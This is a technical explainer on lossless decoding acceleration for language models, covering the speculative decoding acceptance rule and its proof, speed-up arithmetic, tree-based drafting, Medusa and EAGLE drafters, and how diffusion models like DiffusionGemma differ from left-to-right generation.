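# Lossless decoding acceleration and methods that change how language models generate text

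## How language models produce text, and what "lossless" means

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. To generate text, a program runs the network on the text so far, picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. Most chatbots and coding agents produce their output this way. The procedure is slow because a thousand-token answer takes a thousand runs, and each run must wait for the previous one to finish.

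Researchers have found two ways to speed up generation. Speculative decoding and related methods guess several tokens ahead, then check the guesses with the original model and correct them so that the text has the same probabilities as in ordinary decoding. Diffusion language models don't generate text token by token, but start with a block of masked or random tokens and refine the whole block over several rounds. They are different models, so their text doesn't follow the original model's probabilities. How much this difference matters depends on what "the same text" can mean when a model samples tokens at random, and on why generation is slow.

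### One token after another

Write a text as a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_L. An autoregressive, or left-to-right, model gives it the probability

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

that is, the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. This is the chain rule of probability and involves no approximation, since any distribution over texts has such a factorisation. The price comes at the moment of writing. Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, put it at L sequential decisions for an output of L tokens, because the model cannot compute the distribution for a token until all the earlier ones exist.

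Once the model has computed the probabilities, a decoding method picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws one at random, usually after a temperature adjustment that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Other settings exclude less likely tokens, for example by keeping only the k most likely (top-k). In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023) observed that all of these methods amount to ordinary sampling from an adjusted distribution. Greedy decoding is sampling after setting every probability except the largest to zero. This allows a single definition of "lossless" to cover every setting.

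One run of the network is called a forward pass. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each token's representation passes through a stack of layers, and in every layer an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. Each token has a key, used to calculate its relevance to later tokens, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as the text grows. Serving software therefore stores them in a "KV cache" instead of computing them again. According to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, the computation needed to generate n tokens without the cache grows as n² in the parts of the network that process each token separately and as n³ in attention. With the cache, it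 grows as n and n², respectively.

The saving requires extra memory. For LLaMA 2-13B, an older Meta model whose weights fill 26 GB, the keys and values of a single 8,192-token text take another 6.7 GB.

### Where the time goes

A layer that multiplies the vectors of M tokens by a matrix of N × K two-byte weights performs 2MNK arithmetic operations and reads 2NK bytes of weights from memory, or M operations per byte, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). When the model generates one token for one user, M is 1. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for this work, can perform 989 trillion operations per second at this precision and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. It can therefore perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. At one operation per byte,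 its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Engineers call such a workload memory-bound, and call it compute-bound when arithmetic limits the speed. Memory bandwidth therefore caps how fast a model can generate text for a single user, and faster arithmetic would not raise that cap. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates that an H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read 80 GB, its entire memory, so a model of that size can write at most 42 tokens per second if each pass yields one token.

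Processing more tokens per forward pass would speed up generation, but a model can process tokens together only if they are already known. Suppose a process that uses little compute proposes the next five tokens. The large model can process all five in one forward pass, as it does with a prompt, and compute its own distribution at each position, conditioned on the proposed tokens before it. Writing five tokens from scratch takes five passes, because each pass after the first needs the previous pass's token as input.

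Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, explained why scoring a few known tokens takes about as long as producing one. Either way, the model's weights and the stored keys and values of the earlier text must be read from memory once. When the model is split across several chips, the messages between them are so short that their delay hardly depends on their length. In two of three tests with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, speculative sampling exceeded the maximum speed possible at one token per pass (memory bandwidth divided by model size).

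The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) gives a much more extreme measurement. DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model built from the left-to-right model Gemma 4, took only 3.2 times as long for a pass over 256 tokens as Gemma 4 took for a pass over one. Part of the extra time is specific to mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. One token activated 8 experts per layer, while a block of 256 activated about 84, and the hardware had to read all their weights from memory. Checking a speculative draft causes the same kind of delay on a smaller scale.

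All of this assumes that the chip is handling only one request. A busy server processes many requests in a batch, and they all use the same weights once those have been loaded from memory, so tokens from other requests use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. According to How To Scale Your Model, the weight multiplications become compute-bound at 240 tokens per pass on Google's TPU v5e chip with two-byte numbers. This limit applies to the total number of tokens in the batch, so 240 requests with one token each reach it, as do 30 requests with eight candidate tokens each.

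The textbook's formula for the time of one step shows what happens on either side of the limit:

$$t = \frac{B \times \text{cache}}{\text{bandwidth}} + \max\left(\frac{2 \times B \times \text{parameters}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{weights in bytes}}{\text{bandwidth}}\right)$$

Here B is the number of requests, each adding one token, and "cache" is the stored keys and values of one request. For a 30-billion-parameter model with one-byte weights on 16 of these chips, and 8,192 tokens of context per request, How To Scale Your Model estimates that a step takes about 2.5 milliseconds with 4 requests and 21 with 256. If each request submits eight known tokens instead of one, the arithmetic grows eightfold but the memory traffic stays the same. The step still takes 2.5 milliseconds with 4 requests, but about 55 with 256. At 256 requests, the server must therefore gain more than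 2.6 tokens per request per step to be faster than adding one token at a time, even without counting the time needed to produce the drafts. The vLLM team (2026), which develops open-source serving software, reports the same change in practice. Extra tokens are "close to free" at a batch size of 1, but at 256 they compete with real ones for the same arithmetic capacity.

However, a busy server handling long texts may still have some spare computing capacity. Requests share weights but not keys and values, so a bigger batch means more cache to read, and attention stays memory-bound at any batch size. In the example, reading caches takes 16 of the 21 milliseconds at 256 requests, and that time does not grow when each request checks more tokens. *SLIM* (2026), a paper on modelling server performance, cites several studies that found cache traffic to be the main bottleneck at large batches, but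 it also describes the interplay as poorly understood. The batch size at which spare capacity runs out depends on the model and the length of the text.

### The same distribution

Take a left-to-right model together with its sampling settings, and call the pair the reference model. A generation method is lossless relative to that reference if, for every prompt and every possible text x,

$$P_{\text{method}}(x) = p_{\text{reference}}(x).$$

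The condition has to cover whole texts, because each word can have the correct distribution on its own while the combinations are wrong. Suppose the reference answers a question with "San Diego" half the time and "New York" the other half. A method that picked both words at once, independently and with the correct frequencies, would write "San York" a quarter of the time and "New Diego" another quarter. Leviathan et al. and Chen et al. independently proved that a suitable acceptance rule, which keeps or replaces each drafted token, satisfies the condition over whole texts.

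Calling a method "lossless" is informative only if the reference is named. DiffusionGemma's weights can still write left to right, and the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* reports scores for both modes on AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems. Gemma 4 scored 88.3%, DiffusionGemma writing left to right 84.2%, and DiffusionGemma refining blocks 69.1%. A method that exactly reproduced DiffusionGemma's left-to-right output would be lossless relative to those weights but would still score about four points below Gemma 4. Sahoo and colleagues name their reference, the frozen left-to-right model to which their system, Uno, adds drafting weights. They call the speedups of diffusion language models lossy.

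Equal benchmark scores are weak evidence that a method is lossless, because very different distributions over texts can produce the same score. Two models may each solve 45% of a set of problems without solving the same ones. Blockwise parallel decoding (2018), an early method for decoding several tokens at once, aimed to preserve task quality as measured by such scores, and Leviathan and colleagues contrast it with their own guarantee of losslessness. A lossless method can also get a different score by chance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Chen and colleagues measured 45.1% with ordinary sampling and 47.0% with speculative sampling. The difference is three problems, which is not evidence of an improvement. They used such comparisons to look for implementation mistakes and relied on their proof to establish losslessness.

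Two runs of a lossless method can produce different text. With sampling, the reference model's own output varies between runs, and a drafting method uses its random numbers in a different order. Greedy decoding is the special case in which the reference puts all its probability on one text, so in exact arithmetic a lossless method would reproduce that text word for word. However, chips round their results, and the rounding depends on how they group the operations. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the texts may diverge completely from there. Chen and colleagues therefore claim equality only "within hardware numerics". According to the documentation in *Speculative Decoding*, vLLM's developers test that greedy output is the same with and without drafting, but they do not promise identical output across runs, because a change in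 batch size can shift the probabilities slightly.

### Reasoning traces and three questions

Many current models write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer, so slow generation delays the answer much more. Over seven benchmarks, Gemma 4 averaged 7,207 tokens per problem with reasoning and 1,816 without. DeepMind's team measured its speed at 204 tokens per second on one H100 without drafting, at which these outputs would take about 35 seconds and 9 seconds. Long traces also slow reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by generating many attempts, because writing those attempts takes up most of the running time.

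People also read the trace to check what a model is doing. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives an architectural reason why this can work. Within one forward pass, information in a Transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The result of a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a written token, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. A faster method might preserve or remove that property, regardless of its effect on benchmark scores.

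Three questions are worth asking about any fast method: does it change the distribution of texts, does it change the order in which tokens depend on one another, and does anything other than text carry information from one step to the next?

A method can change the distribution of a model's output without changing the left-to-right order in which the text is built. Lenient acceptance does this by keeping more drafted tokens than the exact rule allows. Uno drafts a block of tokens in parallel, then uses its left-to-right weights to select which ones to keep. The kept tokens depend on earlier tokens just as they would if the model had written them one at a time. DiffusionGemma changes the order. Within a block of 256 tokens, it can revise an early word based on a later one, although finished blocks stay fixed.

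An ordinary Transformer carries information outside the text from one step to the next in its stored keys and values, but it can rebuild these from the tokens alone. DiffusionGemma also passes on a "self-conditioning" signal. After each denoising step (one refinement of the whole block), it condenses its probabilities for all 262,000 vocabulary entries at every position into vectors, which the next step receives along with the tokens. This signal can't be rebuilt from the tokens now in the block, because they record only one choice per position. Whether people can still interpret the signal has to be tested experimentally, so *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) works out the consequences both if they can and if they can't.

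## Draft and verify: why speculative decoding keeps the target's distribution

Guesses that take little compute can save a large model most of its forward passes, but some of them will be wrong. The program therefore needs a rule for keeping or replacing guesses without changing the probability of any text. The rule is simple for greedy decoding, where the program keeps a guess if it is the large model's most likely token and otherwise replaces it with that token.

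### From matching to sampling

Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit (2018), in *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models*, used this rule to speed up a translation model. They added an output layer that predicts the next k tokens at once. The model scored these predictions in parallel, and the program kept the longest initial run that greedy decoding would also have produced. In their example, the predictions are "in", "the" and "bus", but the model rates "car" highest after "in the", so the program keeps the first two words and predicts again from there. The pass that checks one block also produces the predictions for the next, so a text of m tokens needs as few as m/k + 1 passes.

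Exact matching reproduces the greedy output of whichever model does the checking. Stern and colleagues got at most 1.9 tokens per pass when they froze the original translation model's weights. Fine-tuning the whole network to predict further ahead raised this to almost 5 and made translation up to 3.3 times as fast, but it changed the model that did the checking. The fastest setting scored 27.9 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with 29.1 for the baseline. A model that enlarges images ran 4 times as fast, partly because the program also accepted pixel values that were close to an exact match.

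Matching works less well when the model samples its tokens. Suppose the target model gives three candidate tokens the probabilities p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the drafter gives them q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The program could draw one token from each distribution and keep the draft if the two agree. This is lossless because the output is always the target's own draw, but independent draws agree only 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 40% of the time. The rule found by Leviathan et al. and Chen et al. is also lossless and would keep the draft 80% of the time here.

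### One round

Speculative decoding repeats the following round until the text is finished:

1. The drafter samples k tokens one after another, each from its distribution q given the text so far and the earlier drafts. The program stores the distributions along with the tokens.
2. The target model processes all k drafts in one forward pass. This gives its distribution p, adjusted for temperature and other sampling settings, at each drafted position and at the position after the last draft.
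3. Going from left to right, the program keeps each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). It always keeps a token that is at least as likely under the target as under the drafter. If the target gives the token only half the drafter's probability, the program keeps it half the time.
4. At the first rejection, the program discards the rejected token and every draft after it, then draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to one:

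$$p'(x) = \frac{\max(0,\ p(x) - q(x))}{\sum_{z} \max(0,\ p(z) - q(z))}.$$

5. If the program has kept all k drafts, it draws a bonus token from the target's distribution at the next position, which the pass in step 2 has already computed.

The method discards any tokens drafted after a rejection because both models computed the distributions for those tokens with the rejected token in the context. Each round adds between 1 and k + 1 tokens and takes one pass of the target, so the method never needs more target passes than ordinary decoding. In a demonstration by Leviathan and colleagues, a target with 97 million parameters and a drafter with 6 million generated a 38-token sentence about the Nikkei share index in nine target passes.

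(Leviathan's team writes p for the target and q for the drafter. Chen and colleagues use the letters the other way round.)

### Why the output follows p exactly

In the example with three candidates, call them A, B and C. The drafter proposes B too often and A too rarely. The acceptance test removes the surplus of B, and the replacement step gives it to A:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
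| Target's probability p | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Drafter's probability q | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of keeping the token if drafted | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | |
| Drafted and kept | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Drawn as a replacement | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Output | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

The same bookkeeping works for any p and q. The probability that the drafter proposes a token y and the program keeps it is

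$$q(y) \times \min\left(1, \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right) = \min(p(y), q(y)).$$

Summing this over all tokens gives the probability of acceptance, so the probability of rejection is

$$1 - \sum_z \min(p(z), q(z)) = \sum_z \big(p(z) - \min(p(z), q(z))\big) = \sum_z \max(0,\ p(z) - q(z)).$$

This is also the denominator of p′. Multiplying the probability of rejection by p′(y) therefore cancels it, and y appears as a replacement with probability max(0, p(y) − q(y)). Adding the two routes gives

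$$\min(p(y), q(y)) + \max(0,\ p(y) - q(y)) = p(y).$$

The sum is always p(y), because it is q(y) plus the shortfall p(y) − q(y) when p(y) is larger than q(y), and p(y) plus zero otherwise.

Chen's team proved this for a single token. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, wrote out the induction that extends it to whole texts. The one-token proof, with the prompt as context, covers the first token. Now suppose that the first t tokens already have the correct joint probability p(x₁, …, x_t). The next token comes either from the accept-or-replace step or from a bonus draw. Both produce it with probability p(x_{t+1} | x₁, …, x_t), so the joint probability of the first t + 1 tokens is

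$$p(x_1, \dots, x_t) \times p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = p(x_1, \dots, x_{t+1}).$$

The argument requires that the program judge each drafted token without looking at the ones after it. The program uses only that token, the draft and target models' distributions at that position, and a fresh random number. Keeping a token therefore doesn't favour some continuations of the draft over others.

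An implementation can still contain mistakes. In *Lossless but Not Free*, Chordiya (2026) ran the acceptance rule 50,000 times on each of four artificial pairs of distributions and found no significant deviation from p. Chordiya then used two small Qwen models to generate about 9,200 tokens with speculative decoding and as many without it. The token frequencies did not differ detectably (p-value 0.976), and the greedy outputs were identical on all five prompts. However, a frequency test can't detect wrong combinations of tokens.

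### Independence from the drafter's state

The one-token proof makes no assumption about where q comes from. Let h stand for everything that is fixed before the drafter draws its token, such as its weights, its internal activations and the drafts rejected in earlier rounds. It may even include activations taken from the target model, which a drafting method called EAGLE uses. Given the text so far, s, and the state h, the drafter samples from some distribution q_h. The probability of emitting y is then

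$$P(y \mid s, h) = \min(p(y \mid s),\ q_h(y)) + \max(0,\ p(y \mid s) - q_h(y)) = p(y \mid s).$$

The result does not contain h, the drafter's internal state, so the next token is statistically independent of that state given the text so far. A drafter can carry hidden information from round to round, which affects how many of its guesses are accepted, but it can't make any continuation more or less likely than it is under the target.

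The proof requires q in the acceptance test to be the distribution the drafter actually sampled from. If the drafter always proposes its most likely token, B, but the program still tests the proposal with q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the program keeps B 60% of the time and otherwise replaces it with A. The output distribution is then (0.4, 0.6, 0), so B is twice as likely as it should be and C never appears.

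The program can fix this by using the drafter's true distribution, which is (0, 1, 0). It then keeps B with probability 0.3 and otherwise draws A or C in the ratio 6 to 1, producing (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) again. The same method works for a drafter that supplies a single guess without probabilities, such as a table of common word sequences.

*DEER* (2025), which uses a diffusion model as the drafter, proves the one-token result for an arbitrary proposal distribution q, but requires q to be positive wherever p is. This condition is unnecessary. For example, q = (0, 1, 0) violates it and still gives the correct output, because the replacement step supplies the tokens that the drafter never proposes.

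The emitted token is independent of the drafter's state before the draw, but not of the drafted token, since the two usually agree. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) point out in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* that replacing the drafter can therefore change the text generated from a given random seed, even though the distribution over texts stays the same. This is inconvenient for anyone who fixes the seed to debug or reproduce results.

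Their alternative gives both models the same random numbers, one number uᵢ for each vocabulary entry. The target picks the token with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ, and the drafter does the same with qᵢ. Each choice follows its own model's distribution, and the program always emits the target's choice, so the text for a given seed no longer depends on the drafter. The two choices agree somewhat less often than under the standard rule. In the example with three candidates, the formula of Daliri and colleagues gives 78.3% agreement, compared with 80% under the standard rule.

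### How often the target accepts a draft

The probability of keeping a draft, averaged over what the drafter might propose, is

$$a = \sum_x \min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|.$$

The term subtracted from 1 is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of tokens. In the example it is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2, so the acceptance rate is 0.8. Identical distributions have a distance of 0 and an acceptance rate of 1. If no token has a nonzero probability in both distributions, the distance is 1 and the program rejects every draft.

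No lossless rule can keep a single drafted token more often than speculative decoding's rule does. The drafter proposes y with probability q(y), and the output must be y with probability p(y), so both can be y with probability at most min(p(y), q(y)). Textbook rejection sampling falls short of this limit because it keeps a drafted y with probability p(y)/(M q(y)), where M is the largest ratio of p to q over all tokens. Leviathan and colleagues show that a version that draws from p after a rejection can be much less efficient than speculative decoding. In the example, M is 1.5, so this method would keep only 1/M, or 67%, of drafts.

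Yin and colleagues proved a similar limit for whole texts. The expected number of rejections in speculative decoding is the sum over positions of the average total variation distance, and no lossless method that accepts or rejects the tokens of a single draft in order has a lower one. Adjusting the acceptance probabilities therefore can't reduce rejections unless it changes the distribution, as lenient acceptance does. Letting the target check several alternative drafts at once can reduce rejections without changing the distribution, because it gives the program more than one candidate at a position.

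Small models' predictions match those of large models surprisingly often. Leviathan's team measured acceptance rates between about 0.5 and 0.9 for drafters roughly a hundredth of the target's size. With LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter dialogue model, as the target, a drafter with 100 million parameters reached 0.57 and one with 8 billion reached 0.74. Even a bigram table, which predicts each token from the previous one alone, reached about 0.2 in translation. Because looking up a table takes almost no time, this still gave an estimated speed-up of 1.25 times.

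### Tokens per round and the speed-up

Suppose that each draft has the same acceptance rate a, provided that the program has kept all the drafts before it. The probability of keeping at least j drafts is then aʲ. Each round also adds one replacement or bonus token, so the expected number of tokens is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}.$$

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, a round adds 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.410 = 3.36 tokens on average, out of a possible 5. Longer drafts have diminishing returns. Drafting a fifth token raises the average by only 0.33, and even an endless draft would average no more than 1/(1 − a) = 5 tokens per round.

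Drafting also takes time. If the drafter needs a fraction c of the target's time for each token, a round takes 1 + kc times as long as an ordinary decoding step, and the speed-up is

$$\frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{(1 - a)(1 + kc)}.$$

With a = 0.8, k = 4 and c = 0.05, the method is 3.36/1.2 = 2.8 times as fast as ordinary decoding. For these values of a and c, the best draft length is eight tokens, but its speed-up of 3.09 is only slightly better than the 3.04 from six tokens. Whenever a is greater than c, at least one draft length is faster than ordinary decoding. The method requires extra arithmetic. At k = 4, the target processes 5 tokens for every 3.36 it adds to the text, about 1.5 times the work of ordinary decoding.

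The formula assumes a constant acceptance rate a, measured among drafts whose predecessors were all accepted. In Chordiya's measurements on a laptop, with a 0.5-billion-parameter drafter and a 3-billion-parameter target, this rate is nearly constant. The program kept 66.4% of the drafts in first position, 48.0% in second, 34.8% in third and 24.2% in fourth. The first rate is therefore 66%, and dividing each later figure by the one before it gives 72%, 73% and 70%. A constant rate of 0.70 gives 2.8 tokens per round, close to the measured value of about 2.7. Chordiya concludes that no constant rate fits, because the overall share of 43% would give only 1.7 tokens, but that share counts every draft discarded after an earlier rejection as a failure.

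The speed-up formula also assumes that checking k drafted tokens takes no longer than writing one token, which was sometimes far from true on the laptop. Speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding in three of Chordiya's five configurations, and 1.6 times as fast with the best pairing. With a 7-billion-parameter target, a pass over five tokens took 165 milliseconds, compared with 43 for an ordinary step, because the software reread the weights for each token in a small batch. In another configuration, the drafter needed 18.0 milliseconds per token and the target only 13.6, so drafting could not have helped at any acceptance rate.

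### The first large models

Leviathan and colleagues, who first described the method in 2022, tested it on T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, serving one request at a time on a single TPU v4 chip. The best drafter, T5-small, with 77 million parameters, made translation 2.6 times as fast with sampling at temperature 1 and 3.4 times as fast with greedy decoding. It made summarisation 2.3 and 3.1 times as fast, respectively.

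A larger drafter guessed better but gave a smaller overall speed-up. In greedy translation, the 800-million-parameter T5-large had an acceptance rate of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for T5-small, but it took 11% of the target's time per token instead of 2%. Decoding with T5-large was only 1.7 times faster. The formula had predicted speed-ups of 2.5 for T5-large and 3.2 for T5-small, so it ranked the two correctly but substantially overestimated the larger one. Leviathan's team attributes such gaps to differences in how well the programs were optimised and to the assumption of a constant acceptance rate.

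Chen and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on 16 TPU v4 chips. With that many chips, communication between them takes up much of a small model's running time and increases with the number of layers. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model would have been fastest on four chips, at 5 milliseconds per token, and slower on all 16. They therefore trained a wide, shallow drafter with 4 billion parameters and 8 layers, compared with Chinchilla's 80 layers. The drafter took 1.8 milliseconds per token, while Chinchilla took 14.1.

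With four drafted tokens per round, the model generated news summaries 1.92 times as fast with sampling and 2.01 times as fast with greedy decoding. On the HumanEval programming problems, it was 2.46 times as fast with sampling. By the formula, the sampling results correspond to acceptance rates of about 0.72 for summaries and 0.85 for code. Chen's team suggests that code is easier to draft because it contains many stock phrases, such as the opening line of a loop. Longer drafts made the time per answer more variable, and for summaries with sampling, three drafted tokens per round worked better than four.

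### Drafting during verification

The target and the drafter still take turns, so each is idle while the other works. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (Kumar, Dao and May, 2026) runs them at the same time. While the target checks one draft, the drafter, on a separate chip, predicts the likely outcomes of the check and prepares a next draft for each. If the actual outcome is among them, the next draft is ready immediately. Otherwise, a fallback supplies it. The target checks every draft by the usual rule, so the method is lossless.

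An outcome consists of the number of draft tokens kept and the replacement or bonus token that follows them. With five draft tokens and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, as in Llama 3.1, there are about 770,000 possible outcomes, too many to prepare for. The drafter's probabilities help narrow them down, because its highest-rated tokens at a position, excluding the one it already proposed there, are good candidates for the replacement or bonus token. Kumar and colleagues report predicting that token with up to 90% accuracy. They prepare more candidates for positions where the run of kept tokens is likely to end.

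They also make replacements easier to predict by changing q. Since replacements come from the positive part of p − q, lowering the drafter's probability for a token makes that token a more likely replacement. In their example, the target's distribution is (0.48, 0.48, 0.02, 0.02) and the drafter's is (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01). After a rejection, the replacement is always the third or fourth token, and it is among the drafter's two prepared candidates half the time. Changing the drafter's distribution to (0.47, 0.47, 0.03, 0.03) leaves the acceptance rate at 0.98, but the replacement is now always the first or second token, and the drafter has prepared for both. The output distribution stays the same because the drafter samples from the altered q and the acceptance test uses it too.

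Kumar's team tested the method on Llama 3.1 70B, running on four H100 chips, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama drafter on a fifth. With greedy decoding and one request at a time, the method averaged 256 tokens per second over four sets of prompts, compared with 162 for the team's own implementation of speculative decoding and 55 for ordinary decoding. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the speeds were 204, 137 and 89, respectively.

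Kumar's team reported that their method was on average 30% faster than the strongest existing speculative decoding software. For the Llama pair, the best setting they found in SGLang, an open-source serving program, produced 202 tokens per second on four chips. The new method was about 27% faster with 25% more chips, so its speed per chip for a single user was almost the same. Across different batch sizes, however, the team found that it offered a better trade-off between speed for each user and total output, even after counting the extra chip.

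In a larger batch, a single wrong prediction holds up every request until the fallback supplies a draft. Above a certain batch size, Kumar and colleagues therefore use random tokens as the fallback, since these take almost no time to produce. The target rejects nearly all of them, but the output still follows the target's distribution.

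## Where the drafts come from: small models, Medusa, EAGLE and multi-token prediction

The acceptance rule preserves the target model's distribution whatever the drafter proposes, so engineers can design drafters purely for speed. Most progress since 2023 has come from drafters that reuse what the target has already computed.

### A separate small model

The simplest drafter is an ordinary language model with far fewer parameters than the target. When developers release a model in several sizes, a smaller one can often serve as the drafter. *SpecInfer* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used drafters 100 to 1,000 times smaller than their targets, so each added less than 1% to memory use.

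Many target models have no suitable smaller model in the same family. In *EAGLE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots from 2023 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The smallest had no drafter. Drafting with a 7-billion-parameter model made the 70-billion one 1.88 times as fast and a 33-billion one 1.12 times as fast, but didn't speed up a 13-billion one. Training a new small model from scratch is expensive. TinyLLaMA, a possible drafter, took 3 trillion tokens to train, and its chat format still didn't match that of the LLaMA 2 chatbots.

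### Medusa: extra heads on the target

A Transformer's last layer produces a vector for each position, called the hidden state. An output layer, or head, converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. *Medusa* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) attached up to five more heads to the same vector, a design that Stern and colleagues had earlier used for translation. The original head predicts the next token, the first Medusa head predicts the one after it, and so on. All the heads run at once, without a second model.

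Head number k computes

$$p^{(k)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_2^{(k)}\left(\text{SiLU}(W_1^{(k)} h) + h\right)\right).$$

Here h is the hidden state, W₁ is a square matrix, SiLU is a smooth function applied to each entry, W₂ turns the result into one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At the start of training, W₁ is zero and W₂ is a copy of the original output matrix, so each new head makes the same prediction as the original one. Training then teaches head k to predict k tokens further ahead. The loss for each head is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct token. Later heads get less weight because their task is harder. The version called Medusa-1 keeps the target's weights frozen. Training the heads for Vicuna 7B, a 2023 chatbot, took five hours on a single A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100.

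The heads all use a vector computed before any of the drafted tokens existed, which limits their accuracy. Suppose the text ends in "I" and the next word might be "am" or "always". The first Medusa head must predict the word after that before either has been chosen. Zhang and colleagues put the accuracy of Medusa's drafts at about 0.6. A single draft from the heads made Vicuna 7B only about 1.5 times as fast, so Cai's team had the target model check many combinations of guesses at once.

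### Checking a tree of drafts

When a drafter's first guess is wrong, its second or third is often right. Miao's team paired a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA target model with a 68-million-parameter drafter. With greedy decoding, the drafter's top guess matched the target's choice 62–70% of the time across five sets of prompts, and one of its top five guesses matched 82–89% of the time. With sampling, offering five candidates instead of one raised the success rate from 52–57% to 96–97%.

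Several candidates at each of several positions form a tree, in which continuations share their common beginnings. Suppose the text so far is "How can I". The drafter suggests "help" or "get" as the next word, "you" or "them" after "help", and "to" after "get". The program sends these five tokens to the target as one sequence. Under ordinary attention, "to" would take in information from "help", "you" and "them", because they come earlier in the list. A modified attention mask, which specifies the tokens that each token can use, prevents this:

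| Drafted token | Position in the text | Drafted tokens it can use, besides itself |
|---|---|---|
| help | 4 | none |
| you | 5 | help |
| them | 5 | help |
| get | 4 | none |
| to | 5 | get |

All five can also use "How can I". Each token therefore has the same context as if its branch were the only one, and the target's probabilities are the same as in ordinary decoding, apart from rounding. One pass covers the whole tree, after which the program keeps the stored keys and values of the accepted branch and discards the others.

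With greedy decoding, the program follows the branch that matches the target's most likely token at each position. When no branch matches, it adds the target's token and starts a new round. Sampling needs an extended acceptance rule, which Miao and colleagues call multi-step speculative sampling. If the program rejects the first candidate, the output must follow the replacement distribution p′, the rescaled positive part of p − q, so the program treats p′ as the new target distribution and applies the usual test to the second candidate. If every candidate fails, it draws the token from the replacement distribution left after the last rejection. The proof for a single token applies at each step, so the output still follows p.

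In the earlier three-token example, with p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), a single candidate passes 80% of the time. After a rejection, p′ is (1, 0, 0), so only A can follow. A second independent draw from q is A with probability 0.4, which raises the success rate to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 88%. If the drafter instead excludes the rejected token, B, and draws from the rescaled remainder, (0.8, 0, 0.2), the rate is 96%. Both versions are lossless, as long as the program tests the second candidate using the distribution it was drawn from.

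Medusa's heads make their predictions independently, so any guess from one head can follow any guess from the head before it. Two guesses from the first head and three from the second give six continuations, with eight tokens to check. Full trees like this grow quickly and contain many unlikely combinations. So Cai and colleagues measured how often each head's first, second and later guesses were correct on sample text, then built a tree by repeatedly adding the token most likely to be accepted. A tree of 64 tokens built this way produced more tokens per pass than full trees of 256. For Vicuna 7B, checking a full tree raised the speed-up from about 1.5 to 1.9 times, and the tree built from measured accuracy raised it to about 2.2.

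### EAGLE: drafting from the target's features

EAGLE's drafter also reads the target's hidden states, called features, but it reads the sampled tokens as well. It has one Transformer layer and a small input layer, and it reuses the target's embedding layer (which turns tokens into vectors) and output head. At each position, it reads the target's feature and the token sampled next, then predicts the next feature. The output head converts this prediction into token probabilities. The drafter then samples a token and repeats the process with the predicted feature and the new token as input.

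In the example with "am" and "always", the drafter receives the sampled word, so it can predict the feature that follows it. In tests on Vicuna 7B, a drafter given only tokens made decoding 1.5 times as fast, one given only features 1.9 times, and one given both 2.8 times.

Zhang's team trained the drafter on 68,000 conversations and kept the target model frozen. The loss combined the error in the predicted feature with the mismatch between the token probabilities computed from the true and predicted features. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 chatbot, the drafter had about a billion trainable parameters, and training took one to two days on four A100s. This drafter made greedy decoding 3.0 to 3.5 times as fast on programming, mathematics and instruction-following tasks.
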